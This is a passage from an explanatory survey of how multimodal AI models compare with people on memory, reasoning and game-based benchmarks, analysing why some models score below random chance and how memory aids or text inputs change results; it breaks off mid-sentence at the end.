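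For the human baseline, 24 adults answered questions from a subset of 640, with 20 per task. They could hear each clip only once. The table compares their memory scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall.

| Memory task | What the listener does | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory span | Picks out the exact order of a spoken sequence | 98.0 | 100 |
| Associative memory | Learns invented words and matches them to meanings | 85.0 | 90 |
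| Working memory | Keeps track of a list while speakers change it | 56.5 | 100 |
| Sound patterns | Answers questions about voices and other sounds | 53.2 | 45 |
| Meaningful memory | Answers questions about a story or conversation | 49.9 | 65 |
| Free recall | Recalls unrelated words slipped into a conversation | 26.5 | 99.4 |

Free recall shows the largest difference, for much the same reason as Digit Span. People have to remember the words after the clip ends, whereas a model can still draw on the audio in its input. This access does not guarantee a high score, since the open-weight model Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 100 on memory span but only 12.2 on free recall.

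No model matched people on sound patterns. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models can store information but struggle to use it flexibly. The scores do not support that interpretation very well, because Gemini scored 100 on keeping track of a changing list, which is a better test of using memory. The weakness may lie more in hearing than in memory, since one of the sound-pattern questions asks how many different people spoke, and a listener can get that wrong by failing to tell two voices apart.

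The human lead of 8 points could be due to chance, because a score of 45 means 9 correct answers out of 20, with a standard error of about 11 points. On the full set of questions, which people did not take, Gemini scored 59.

On the reasoning tests, people averaged 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.9%, the opposite of what one would expect from the slogan about superhuman memory and poor reasoning. People scored 76.9% at finding what a group of sounds had in common, but only 49.8% on quantitative problems and 40.4% on sequential ones. In one sequential task, a male voice means "reverse the list" and a female voice means "repeat every item". If the list is apple, banana, pear and the listener hears a man and then a woman, the correct answer is pear, pear, banana, banana, apple, apple.

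That is hard to do by ear, though easy on paper. Jin and colleagues point out that people could not readily write down intermediate steps, and they treat 55.7% as a reference for these conditions rather than a limit on human reasoning. So the human reasoning score is low partly because the test relies heavily on memory. A model that scores higher may be benefiting from the same access to its input that helps it in free recall.

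People still outscored all 26 models in auditory processing, which includes telling speech sounds apart and locating a sound in space. They scored 64.0, though Gemini came close with 61.0. The strongest models have more trouble perceiving sounds and images than reasoning about them.

### A benchmark modelled on the children's test

Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, built KidGym, a set of 12 small games on a grid, starting from the Wechsler scale for young children. The games cover memory, planning, learning, perception reasoning and carrying out simple instructions. Each game has three difficulty levels, with 100 randomly generated rounds per level. Most of the models tested date from 2025, including GPT-5.

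The human players were university students aged 20 to 25. No children took part, although the paper's title might suggest that models do worse than children. The students succeeded in at least 92% of rounds on every game and level, which shows that the games are easy for adults.

In the main memory game, one to three objects appear at the edge of the screen and then vanish, and the player has to pick them out. GPT-5 succeeded in 99% to 100% of rounds. In the puzzle game, the player arranges four pieces to match an abstract picture. GPT-5 succeeded in 30%, 6% and 1% of rounds as the difficulty increased, compared with about 25%, 8% and 4% for random play.

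OmniPlay's Normalized Performance Score makes the contrast at the hardest level easier to see:

- **Memory:** 100 × (0.99 − 0.02) / (1.00 − 0.02) = 99
- **Abstract puzzle:** 100 × (0.01 − 0.04) / (1.00 − 0.04) = −3

GPT-5 comes very close to showing both superhuman memory and below-random reasoning, but falls short on both. It failed one memory round in 100 while people failed none, so its memory score is just below the human baseline. Its puzzle score does not establish that it did worse than guessing, because guessing with a 4% chance of success per round would produce one success or none in about 9% of 100-round tests.

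GPT-5 did much better when the picture showed something it could name, such as a goldfish with a missing head, finding the right piece in 74%, 60% and 41% of rounds. Ye and colleagues conclude that models struggle with abstract images that are hard to describe in words. This fits Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' finding that models did better on verbal algebra problems.

As in the other tests, the memory games require little retention, because Ye and colleagues gave models every earlier screen along with the current one, so objects that had vanished remained available. GPT-5 still scored only 67 out of 100 for memory overall. It was near-perfect on two of the four games behind that score. The other two also require the player to find the shortest route through a maze or complete a picture, and GPT-5's weighted success rates there were about 16% and 54%. The overall score therefore reflects planning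 and vision more than forgetting.

### Why another set of human tests finds memory weakest

Hendrycks and colleagues, who also draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, score models on ten abilities worth 10 points each. Their results seem at first to contradict the others, because the models score lowest on one kind of memory.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
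| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

On these tests, the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0 and was the bottleneck.

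The disagreement disappears when the kinds of memory are considered separately. Working memory for text accounts for 2 of the 10 working memory points, and both models earned full marks on it. This agrees with the Wechsler result, since digit strings are text. The points GPT-5 lost were for tasks involving sound or images. It also earned 0 of the 2 points for visual reasoning, consistent with the weak results on other visual puzzles.

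Only Hendrycks and colleagues test storage, which is a separate ability. They ask the model about material from earlier sessions, whereas Digit Span, free recall and KidGym all put the material into the model's input and question the model while it is still there. A model can repeat nine digits perfectly and still remember nothing from earlier sessions.

Even the Wechsler subtest that looks most like a test of long-term memory does not test whether a model can store new information. It asks general knowledge questions, and all ten models ranked at or above the 99.6th percentile. A person who can name the first US president must have learned and remembered the fact, so a correct answer is evidence that the person can store facts. A model learned the fact during training and can keep answering such questions afterward without being able to store anything new.

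Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs as a way to compensate for a model's lack of lasting memory. Users paste a whole codebase or a record of past conversations into the model's context. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

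### Whether human norms apply to models

People with good working memory also tend to reason well, so psychologists use digit-span scores to learn about more than memory for digits. Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!*, found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning in four large samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that either ability predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other.

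Later estimates of the correlation between working memory and intelligence were lower. The meta-analysis *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) estimated the correlation with general intelligence at about 0.48. A reply, *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs* (Kane, Hambrick and Conway, 2005), reanalysed 14 data sets and found a median correlation of 0.72. It used factors extracted from several tests to filter out the noise in any single one. A correlation of 0.72 means that the two abilities share about half their variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

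These correlations give a rough prediction of the reasoning index for a person whose working memory index is 145, or 45 points above average. With a correlation of 0.72, the prediction is 100 + 0.72 × 45 = 132. With 0.48, it is 122. The correlations describe underlying abilities, so a prediction from one real test to another should be somewhat closer to 100, but still above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a working memory index of 145, but its perceptual reasoning index was 81.

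One plausible explanation is that memory and reasoning share a limit in people but not in models. People solving a matrix puzzle have to hold one rule in mind while looking for the next, so those who can hold more in mind can usually solve more puzzles. A model with the whole problem in its input does not face that limit in the same way, so a perfect digit span is weak evidence of its other abilities.

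The Wechsler scores alone cannot prove this, because poor vision would lower a model's perceptual reasoning score even if it reasoned well. In RAIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people at both memory and reasoning, but one model's results cannot show whether the two abilities rise together across models. They do in people, but that correlation comes from people tested under human conditions, and researchers cannot assume that it holds for models.

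Some of the researchers who use human tests accept much of this criticism. Ye and colleagues argue that the Wechsler working memory index does not apply to models, which retain information easily but have difficulty integrating and using it. They also reject processing speed, because a model's speed depends largely on its size and hardware. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions differed from those used to establish the norms, and they advise care in drawing conclusions about everyday tasks.

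Hendrycks and colleagues argue that human tests are still the best available measure, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence and psychologists have spent more than a century working out which abilities it involves. Testing those abilities narrowly also makes it less likely that a strength in one will mask a weakness in another, as can happen on a broad task. Ye and colleagues add that people increasingly use models for work that requires a mixture of abilities, so a list drawn from human cognition is a sensible guide to what to test.

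This is a good argument for borrowing the list of abilities, and often the tasks, but a weaker one for borrowing the norms, which assume that the test-taker heard the digits once and had to remember them. KidGym and RAIL avoid part of the problem by using new tasks with newly collected human scores. Even then, a model may have the material in its input while a person has to recall it, and a model with a high memory score would still need a separate test of reasoning.

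## Tests on which models score at or below random choice

Researchers compare a model with random choice to test whether it has any ability at a task. A score below random is hard to interpret because a model can lose points in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

### Ways to do worse than guessing

A model can score at or below chance for several reasons, but only following a consistent wrong rule is a reasoning error in the ordinary sense. On a test of 300 questions with five options each, random guessing averages 60 correct answers. A model that follows a consistent wrong rule could get none right. A model that guesses evenly but gives a readable answer to only 195 questions would average 39. In a game, a model may score low because it stops early or issues no commands. Any low score may also be sampling noise.

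A fixed preference for one letter is not enough to push a score below random. If the test-maker shuffles the options, a model that always answers "A" will still average about 60.

The random player also has an advantage over a model that misinterprets the task, because it never gives a forbidden answer or move. A model has to identify what is permitted and write its choice in the required format.

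### A score of 13% where guessing earns 20%

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 multimodal models on topological relations, the features of a scene that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a rope is knotted or a sheep is inside a fence. In eight of the 13 tasks, which the researchers call reasoning, the model answers questions about pictures. In the other five, which they call planning, the model works on a puzzle and sees the new state after each action. Each task has 150 Easy and 150 Hard items, for a total of 3,900. A program generates the items and their correct answers.

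In the Assembly task, the model sees a piece of furniture and five proposed ways of splitting it into two parts. Only one of the five pairs would make up the original object. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, chose correctly on 39 of 300 items, or 13%, where a guesser would average 60. The spread of a guesser's scores shows how unusual that is:

Standard deviation = √(300 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 6.9

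(39 − 60) / 6.9 ≈ −3.0

A guesser would score 39 or lower only about once in 1,000 attempts. But Ge and colleagues report 104 reasoning scores, from 13 models on eight tasks. If all of them came from guessing, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be up to about 10%. For the 13 Assembly scores alone, it would be a little over 1%. When a low score is picked out after looking through the whole table, the appropriate figure is closer to 10%.

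On 890 further Assembly items, Gemma scored 19.1%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. InternVL3.5, another open-weight model, scored 12.7%, which is more than five standard deviations below the 20% expected from guessing and too low to be explained by luck. But InternVL3.5 had scored 20.3% on the original 300 items, so neither model was clearly below random on both sets.

Gemma's shortfall came mostly from the Hard items, where it got 13 of 150 right, compared with 26 of 150 on the Easy items. Each wrong option on the Hard level replaces one part of the object with a similar part from another object. No obvious rule would lead a model to avoid the correct option on these items.

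Unusable answers are another plausible explanation. Gemma also scored zero on three other tasks, including one about the order of beads on a string. In 72 of the Hard bead questions, the model has to choose one of four labels to describe how two strings are related, and each label is correct 18 times. A model that always gave the same label would get 18 right. Gemma got none, so it either chose a wrong label almost every time or often failed to give a label that the scoring program could read. The scores don't show which happened, and Ge and colleagues classified the failures of only two models, neither of them Gemma.

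### Below-random averages in MindTopo

Random guessing scores an average of 7.93% on the eight reasoning tasks, or about 190 correct answers out of 2,400. This is lower than on an ordinary multiple-choice test because many questions ask for a number, a list or a full sequence. All six open-weight models scored below the guessing average.

| Open-weight model | Correct answers of 2,400 | Average | Standard deviations below guessing |
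|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 166 | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 158 | 6.6% | 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 155 | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 | 149 | 6.2% | 3.2 |
| Nemotron Nano | 134 | 5.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 103 | 4.3% | 6.7 |

One commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, also scored below random choice, but its 7.3% is well within the range expected from chance. Chance alone does not explain the lowest scores in the table.

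InternVL3.5 probably scored below random because it often gave no usable answer. Ge and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). They classified 46% of the 280 wrong answers they examined on the reasoning tasks as failures to follow instructions, mostly replies that hit the limit before reaching an answer. If that share holds for all its wrong answers, InternVL3.5 gave no usable answer to about 43% of the questions and got about 11% of the rest right, which is above the guessing rate. This estimate is rough because the questions it answered may have been easier to guess. It suggests that a model can score below random overall even if it does no worse than random on the questions it answers.

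Scores also depend on the difficulty of the items. The same six models averaged between 12% and 30% on reasoning on a larger set of 8,780 items, many of them easier.

A score above random can be just as misleading. In 75 of the Hard maze questions, the model lists which of five points someone could reach from a starting point. Choosing a random set of points succeeds about 3% of the time. But in 13 of these questions none of the points is reachable, so a model that always answered "none" would score 17% without looking at the maze. Picking uniformly among the permitted answers is a convenient baseline, but a model can sometimes beat it without understanding the task.

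#### Why planning scores could hardly fall below random

Random play almost never solves the five planning puzzles. It succeeded in 2.67% of rounds of Untangle, in which the player moves the ends of ropes until none cross, and in no rounds of the other four games. Because scores cannot fall below zero, a model could not do worse than random in those four games.

Comparing scores with chance therefore does not reveal the clearest example of a wrong rule in the planning results. In the Easy version of Swap, the player rearranges lettered blocks, and any block may swap with the empty cell. Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5 often played as if only blocks next to the empty cell could move, as in an ordinary sliding puzzle. Such misunderstandings of the task accounted for 67% of the Swap failures that Ge and colleagues examined.

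Untangle is a game in which a model can score below random choice, and InternVL3.5 did, solving none of the 300 rounds. All 35 of the failures that Ge and colleagues examined involved a reply that was cut off before the end. Illegal moves can also make a model lose rounds. An illegal move uses up a turn without changing the board, and the model gets no message explaining why nothing happened.

#### The strongest models

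GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, averaged 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. The next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 24.3% and 19.8%. All 13 models scored lower on planning than on reasoning, though the two averages come from different tasks and aren't on a common scale of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's planning score fell from 81.9% on Easy to 17.7% on Hard.

Even GPT-6 Astra scored below random once, on the Hard level of the Hole task, in which models count the holes that go all the way through a board. Random guessing would score 6.67% across the task's two levels. At that rate, it would get about 10 of the 150 Hard items right, but 12 of the 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, got none right.

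The way Ge and colleagues built the boards suggests a reason for the below-random score. Every Hard board has at least one hole with a band across its middle, which counts as two holes. A player who counts each of these as one will undercount on every Hard board, unless a second mistake cancels the first. The Easy level has 50 boards with divided holes and 100 without, and GPT-6 Astra got exactly 100 of the 150 right. The scores are consistent with a model that counts well but consistently applies the wrong rule to divided holes. If that rule caused the below-random score, we can infer little from it about the model's reasoning in general.

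Training can raise very low scores. When Ge and colleagues trained a model with only 2 billion parameters on Easy items, its average on five reasoning tasks rose from 14.2% to 51.5%, but its average on four planning tasks rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. In this experiment, the model had to write out its whole plan in advance, which is harder than responding to each new state.

#### How people did

Ge and colleagues compare people with the models only on the Easy items among the 3,900. Five professional annotators had worked through an earlier release of the benchmark, which supplied the Easy items for 12 of the 13 tasks. Most of the Hard items have no human score, so the averages over all 3,900 items have no human baseline.

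| Easy level | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning average | 94.2% | 76.3% |
| Planning average | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| Flat maze | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Swap | 100% | 100% |
| Beads | 93.0% | 52.0% |
| Hole | 99.6% | 66.7% |
| Untangle | 100% | 18.0% |

The planning gap comes almost entirely from Untangle. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 98% on the other four planning games, so its Easy results don't show a general weakness in planning. The annotators also had advantages the models lacked, including video training and 300 practice examples. That practice may have helped them most on tasks with unusual rules, such as the one for divided holes.

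People also did much better than the models on the larger set of 8,780 items, averaging 96.5% on reasoning and 99.9% on planning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 11 models that Ge and colleagues ran on that set, averaged 73.4% on reasoning and 59.8% on planning.

### Stopping before the puzzle is solved

Models have scored near random choice on visual tests before. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2025), Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues introduced the SPACE benchmark and found that the leading models of the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. In January 2026, *BabyVision*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, reported a score of 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on basic visual tasks, compared with 94.1% for adults. These scores compare the model with people and don't show how close it was to random choice.

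Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, looked more closely at scores below chance. Their five kinds of puzzle involve manipulating a picture in the mind:

- fitting shapes into an outline
- turning hinged shapes to match a silhouette
- working out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper
- moving vehicles so that a red car can leave a crowded car park
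- sliding tiles to restore a scrambled photograph

Each puzzle has five levels, based on the minimum number of steps needed to solve it. On Level 5, all the models compared across puzzles, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored at or below chance. Most could not reliably beat chance even on Level 1, except at fitting shapes.

Zeller and colleagues report that models scored below chance mainly because they stopped before using all their moves, rather than because they misjudged what a move would do. For the car park and the sliding tiles, they define chance as the probability that six random moves will reach the solution at any point. A Level 5 puzzle takes at least five moves, so a model that stops after four will fail even if all four were correct, while six random moves will occasionally succeed.

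Stopping early can still reflect a failure of reasoning, for instance if the model wrongly concludes that it has finished. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to misjudge the difficulty of the car-park puzzles. People spent longer on harder ones, but the model used no more tokens on Level 5 than on Level 3. Allowing GPT-5.1 to reason more made little difference to its accuracy, even though it used 13 times as many tokens on its high reasoning setting.

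When Zeller and colleagues described the car-park puzzle in text, giving each vehicle's position, size and direction, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people did with the picture. The text version takes planning and a good deal of geometry, so these models' low scores on the pictures do not show that they were unable to plan. Zeller and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was understanding and manipulating the visual scene.

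Each level has only 30 puzzles. A guesser with a 10% chance of solving each one would solve none in about 4% of tests, and with a 5% chance this would happen in about 21%. Individual scores just below chance therefore mean little, but the decline in scores with difficulty across all five types of puzzle is convincing. The human participants were five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, and they tried only the car-park puzzles. They solved more than 60% on Level 5, with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle.

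### Where OmniPlay's negative scores came from

OmniPlay's random agent is much harder to beat than MindTopo's because OmniPlay's strategy game gives credit for each objective completed. The game's raw score is the average of the percentage of objectives completed and a tactical score out of 100 that depends on points and efficiency. On the medium level, an agent moving its soldiers at random completed 58% of the objectives. The table shows how Bie and colleagues' figures produce the Normalized Performance Scores. The raw scores and the row for noisy pictures are calculated from their results.

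| Strategy game, medium level | Objectives completed | Tactical score | Raw score | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 78.8 | 83.4 | 74 |
| Random agent | 58% | 22.9 | 40.4 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 46.5% | 23.7 | 35.1 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, noisy picture | 27.5% | 14.2 | 20.9 | −34 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 28% | 11.5 | 19.8 | −35 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 20% | 11.6 | 15.8 | −42 |
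| VITA-1.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −69 |

VITA-1.5's score is the lowest in the benchmark, and it follows directly from a raw score of zero:

100 × (0 − 40.4) / (98.8 − 40.4) ≈ −69

A commander who gave no orders would presumably get the same result, and so might one whose orders the game rejected or one who kept sending soldiers to the wrong places. Bie and colleagues do not report how many commands were invalid in this game, so their results don't show which explanation is right. VITA-1.5 did have trouble producing valid output in other tests. It averaged 15 to 36 invalid actions per maze, depending on the level, and 30% of its transcriptions on the hard memory level were unreadable.

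Qwen-2.5-Omni's total score of −9 is not clearly different from random play, given the reported standard error of 6 points. The model completed fewer objectives than the random agent but had a slightly higher tactical score.

The row for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a noisy picture comes from an experiment in which Bie and colleagues added speckles and blur to the map. The model planned well with a clear map but scored well below random with the noisy one. The random agent ignores the map, so noise would not affect it. This is the best evidence in OmniPlay that a model can be able to plan and still get a negative strategy score. The experiment doesn't show that the open-weight models failed for the same reason, but poor vision could have been enough to cause their low scores.

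VITA-1.5's score of −9 in the rule-discovery game is weak evidence, because it is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The game's scoring also gives up to 5 points out of 100 for switching colours and takes away up to 15 for repeated errors on the same colour. A random clicker does fairly well on both without learning any of the notes, while a model that gets stuck on one colour loses points. The published totals don't show whether VITA-1.5 got stuck in this way.

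The negative memory scores are all small, between −8 and −2, and most are within two standard errors of zero. Many of the open-weight models' transcriptions were unusable. The scoring program could not read 50% to 60% of Qwen-2.5-Omni's answers and 50% to 70% of Baichuan-Omni-1.5's, depending on the level.

Bie and colleagues identify a specific cause only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the easy and medium levels, it left out the first icon and listed the rest in the right order. If the sequence is star, moon, sun, tree and a model answers moon, sun, tree, every item is one place too early, so none matches the icon in its position. The model therefore earned zero points, while the random agent averaged 0.3 on the easy level through lucky clicks. This difference gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of −8. Bie and colleagues call this a failure to follow the format, since the model had identified the other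 icons and their order correctly.

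## Experiments that supply a memory aid or change the form of the input

A low score on a reasoning task doesn't show which step went wrong. A model that misread the picture, or lost track of what it had found, may still have reasoned well from the information it had. Researchers can look for the faulty step by changing one part of the task and keeping the rest the same. If a model fails with a picture but succeeds when it gets the same facts as text, it was able to do the reasoning. If it succeeds when it is given a running record of what it has found, memory was the obstacle. The method works only if the aid doesn't solve part of the puzzle.

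### A hint in the rule-discovery game

In OmniPlay's rule-discovery game, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20% of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed none. When Bie and colleagues added a list of colours and their notes to the prompt, both models completed every round. Pro's NPS rose from 28 to 77, and Flash's rose from 11 to 59. The four open-weight models still completed no rounds when given the same kind of list.

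The meaning of this result depends on what was on the list. In one place, Bie and colleagues describe it as the mapping the model has "currently learned", which suggests a running record of links the model had already found. In that case the model still had to discover every link by clicking, and its failure in the standard game would then be mostly a failure to keep track of the links. But they also write that the hint tests whether a model can apply knowledge "rather than discover it". If the list held the whole answer from the first click, the game no longer required reasoning, and completing every round shows only that the two Gemini models can follow a list.

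The running record fits the scores better, though not decisively. A player who knew every note in advance could click straight up the scale and earn all 100 points. With the list, Pro averaged 73 and Flash 62, while people averaged 88 even though they had to find the links themselves. The Gemini models were evidently still making wrong or unnecessary clicks, as they would if they were exploring. The open-weight models' results fit either reading, since a model that discovers little would have little on its list.

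### The list in the memory game

The memory game has an aid built in, the written sequence in the model's prompt. Removing it on the hard level left Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcription intact but cut its correct clicks from 10.2 to 1.0. Here is the NPS for the clicking phase alone:

- **With the list:** 100 × (10.2 − 0.1) / (2.6 − 0.1) = 404
- **Without the list:** 100 × (1.0 − 0.1) / (2.6 − 0.1) = 36

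Without the list, Gemini also made fewer correct clicks than people on the easy level (0.6 against 3.7) and the medium level (1.1 against 2.5). The human players evidently had no list, though Bie and colleagues do not say this. The fair comparison is therefore with Gemini's scores without the list, which are below human level for carrying out the sequence.

This still doesn't prove that the model's memory is poor. We can't tell from the results whether its own transcript was in its input when it began clicking. If it was, the model failed to act on a correct list it had just written. If it wasn't, the score reflects the lack of a record to consult. Removing the text may also have removed instructions the model needed for clicking.

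In another experiment, the prompt told the model which step of the sequence it had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate rose from 70% to 90% on easy sequences, from 10% to 70% on medium ones, and from 60% to 80% on hard ones. All the success rates in these experiments are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per condition, so the gain on the hard level may amount to two runs. The hint could not have affected the earlier transcription phase, yet the number of correct positions there fell from 13.5 to 12.0. Differences of an item or two are therefore probably noise, but the fall from 10.2 correct clicks to 1.0 is not.

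### Text in place of pictures and sound

Bie and colleagues also tested the strategy game with the spoken advice written into the text prompt. On the medium level, Gemini 2.5 Flash's NPS rose from 6 to 65, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 74 to 84. Qwen-2.5-Omni stayed slightly below random play. MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell from −42 to −65, although the paper's main text reports an improvement for all models.

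Flash had looked barely better than chance at planning, and changing the format closed most of its gap with people. However, the guidance is itself tactical advice, so Flash may have become better at following someone else's plan. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a problem with sound than of hidden planning ability.

Performance in the maze experiments also depended heavily on the combination of inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 134 steps on the hard mazes instead of 36 when the voice contradicted the correct visual cues and text, and 157 when the text gave reversed directions. The false voice hardly affected Flash, but the false text raised its step count from 37 to 124.

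Models sometimes did better with less input, a result that Bie and colleagues call "less is more". MiniCPM-o-2.6 needed 45 steps on the hard mazes without the picture and 100 with it. On the medium mazes, however, removing the picture raised its step count from 32 to 47. Removing the text helped more consistently, lowering the step counts of both MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Qwen-2.5-Omni at every level. A low score with all the inputs can therefore understate what a model can do.

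*Lost in the Grid* (November 2026) makes a cleaner comparison because it presents the same 150 mazes as images and as equivalent text. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 8.0% of them from images and 64.7% from text. It correctly answered 17.5% of questions about where things were in an image, and adding a ruler to the image raised this to 86.7%.

The same study also shows that not every failure is a failure of sight. The researchers traced the other four models' main problem to the rules of the maze. These models scored only 25% to 36% on a text version of the test that the first model passed 91.3% of the time.

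#### The N-back task with a grid

*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares text and image input using the N-back task, a test of working memory. Models saw a series of grids, each with an X in one cell, and had to report whether the X was in the same place as one, two or three grids earlier. Some models saw the grids as typed characters and others saw them as images, with identical sequences and instructions.

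The main vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was much less sensitive to matches when it got images instead of text. Yet it was better at finding the X in a single image than in a single typed grid. On the largest grid, it named the right cell 80.5% of the time from an image and 53.5% from text. Its difficulty was in comparing an image with an earlier one. Two other pairs of models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same order of results.

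Liang and colleagues then examined how strongly the model leaned towards "match" on each trial. Even when the instructions called for a comparison two or three grids back, its leaning most closely followed whether the current grid repeated the one just before it. The test therefore measured partly whether the model was doing the right task, and not just its memory capacity. The models were small and had to answer with a single symbol, so larger models that reason first may do better.

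#### Failures that survive a change of form

Some failures remain when neither memory nor the form of the input is a likely cause. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested language models on simple two-player games with fixed rules, in which the player can see everything that matters on each turn. For small games of this kind, a computer can calculate the best move. The models still fell short of optimal play against different opponents, and changing the representation of the game made little difference. This result is much better evidence of a weakness in reasoning or planning than a low score on a picture puzzle.

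A change in the input can also cast doubt on a success. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots. One of their tests hid the button the agent had to press. If the agent still clicked in the right place, they took this as a sign that it relied on remembered layouts instead of reading the screen. They concluded that memorisation often outweighed reasoning. Memorisation here means patterns learned in training, not anything the agent retained during the task. The inference from correct clicks to memorisation is open to question, because a person might also sensibly click the gap where a form's "OK" button should be.

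### Separating forgetting from bad decisions

*Beyond the Current Observation* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RNG-Bench, which has two games that require players to act on things they can no longer see. In Matching Pairs, the player turns over two cards at a time and has to remember where each picture was. In 3D Maze, the player sees only the view ahead and has to build a map.

Each model plays under two conditions. In the normal one, it gets the current view and the history of the game. In the other, the prompt also supplies the hidden information at every step. The researchers compare the two scores:

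Memory Gap = 100 × (1 − normal score / score with the information supplied)

For example, a model that scores 40 normally and 80 with the information has a Memory Gap of 50. A model that scores 40 both times has a gap of 0, so something other than memory must be limiting its score. The leading models had gaps of 46 to 51 in Matching Pairs and 31 to 41 in 3D Maze. Ding and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors came from forgetting rather than poor decisions.

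"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the earlier images were still in the model's input and models did far better when the cards were text. In the project's own documentation, Ding and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 solved Matching Pairs perfectly in text, but matched only 38.3% and 43.3% of pairs when the cards showed images of visual noise. On a large board, GPT-5.4 matched 62.3% of pairs with a written record of its moves but only 15.3% without one, although the images still showed every card it had turned over. The models could keep track of written facts but had difficulty turning earlier images into facts they could use.

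Another problem with the maze is that its aid, a small map of the true maze, shows corridors the player hasn't visited, which even a player with perfect memory would not know about. The 31 to 41 points therefore include the benefit of not having to explore, so forgetting must account for only part of them. The Matching Pairs aid is fairer because it restores only cards the player has already seen.

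#### Memory and perception modules

Another way to separate these factors is to switch parts of the harness on and off, as *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does with six well-known games. Its perception module replaces the picture of a board with a written table containing entries such as "Box at (2,3)". Its memory module records recent states and moves and adds written lessons from them.

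An earlier version of the paper, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), reports results for 13 models. Without the harness, 40% of runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play, while with it, 86.7% of runs beat it. The two modules helped in different games, as these average scores show.

| Player | Sokoban, no aid | Sokoban, memory | Sokoban, text board | 2048, no aid | 2048, memory | 2048, text board |
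|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 |
| Random play | 0 | n/a | n/a | 100.4 | n/a | n/a |

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where a single wrong push can make the level impossible. Giving the board as text helped o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, but the memory module alone did not help them, so their poor results with the picture were at least partly failures of perception. GPT-4o scored zero even with both aids.

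In 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick scored well below random play without help. The memory module raised both to roughly the random level, which doesn't show that either model has any skill at the game. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the module's lessons, so some of the gain may come from o3's reasoning rather than from memory alone.

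Agents that operate phones similarly depend on stored information. In a 40-task experiment reported in *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), researchers removed parts of several agents' memory. Without long-term memory, one agent's success rate over three attempts fell from 45% to 25%. Without short-term memory, the agents hardly functioned.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests and how it scores

The largest effect of this kind comes from a test of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as the third in a series of reasoning benchmarks. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't matter. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private so that developers can't train on them.

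The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is:

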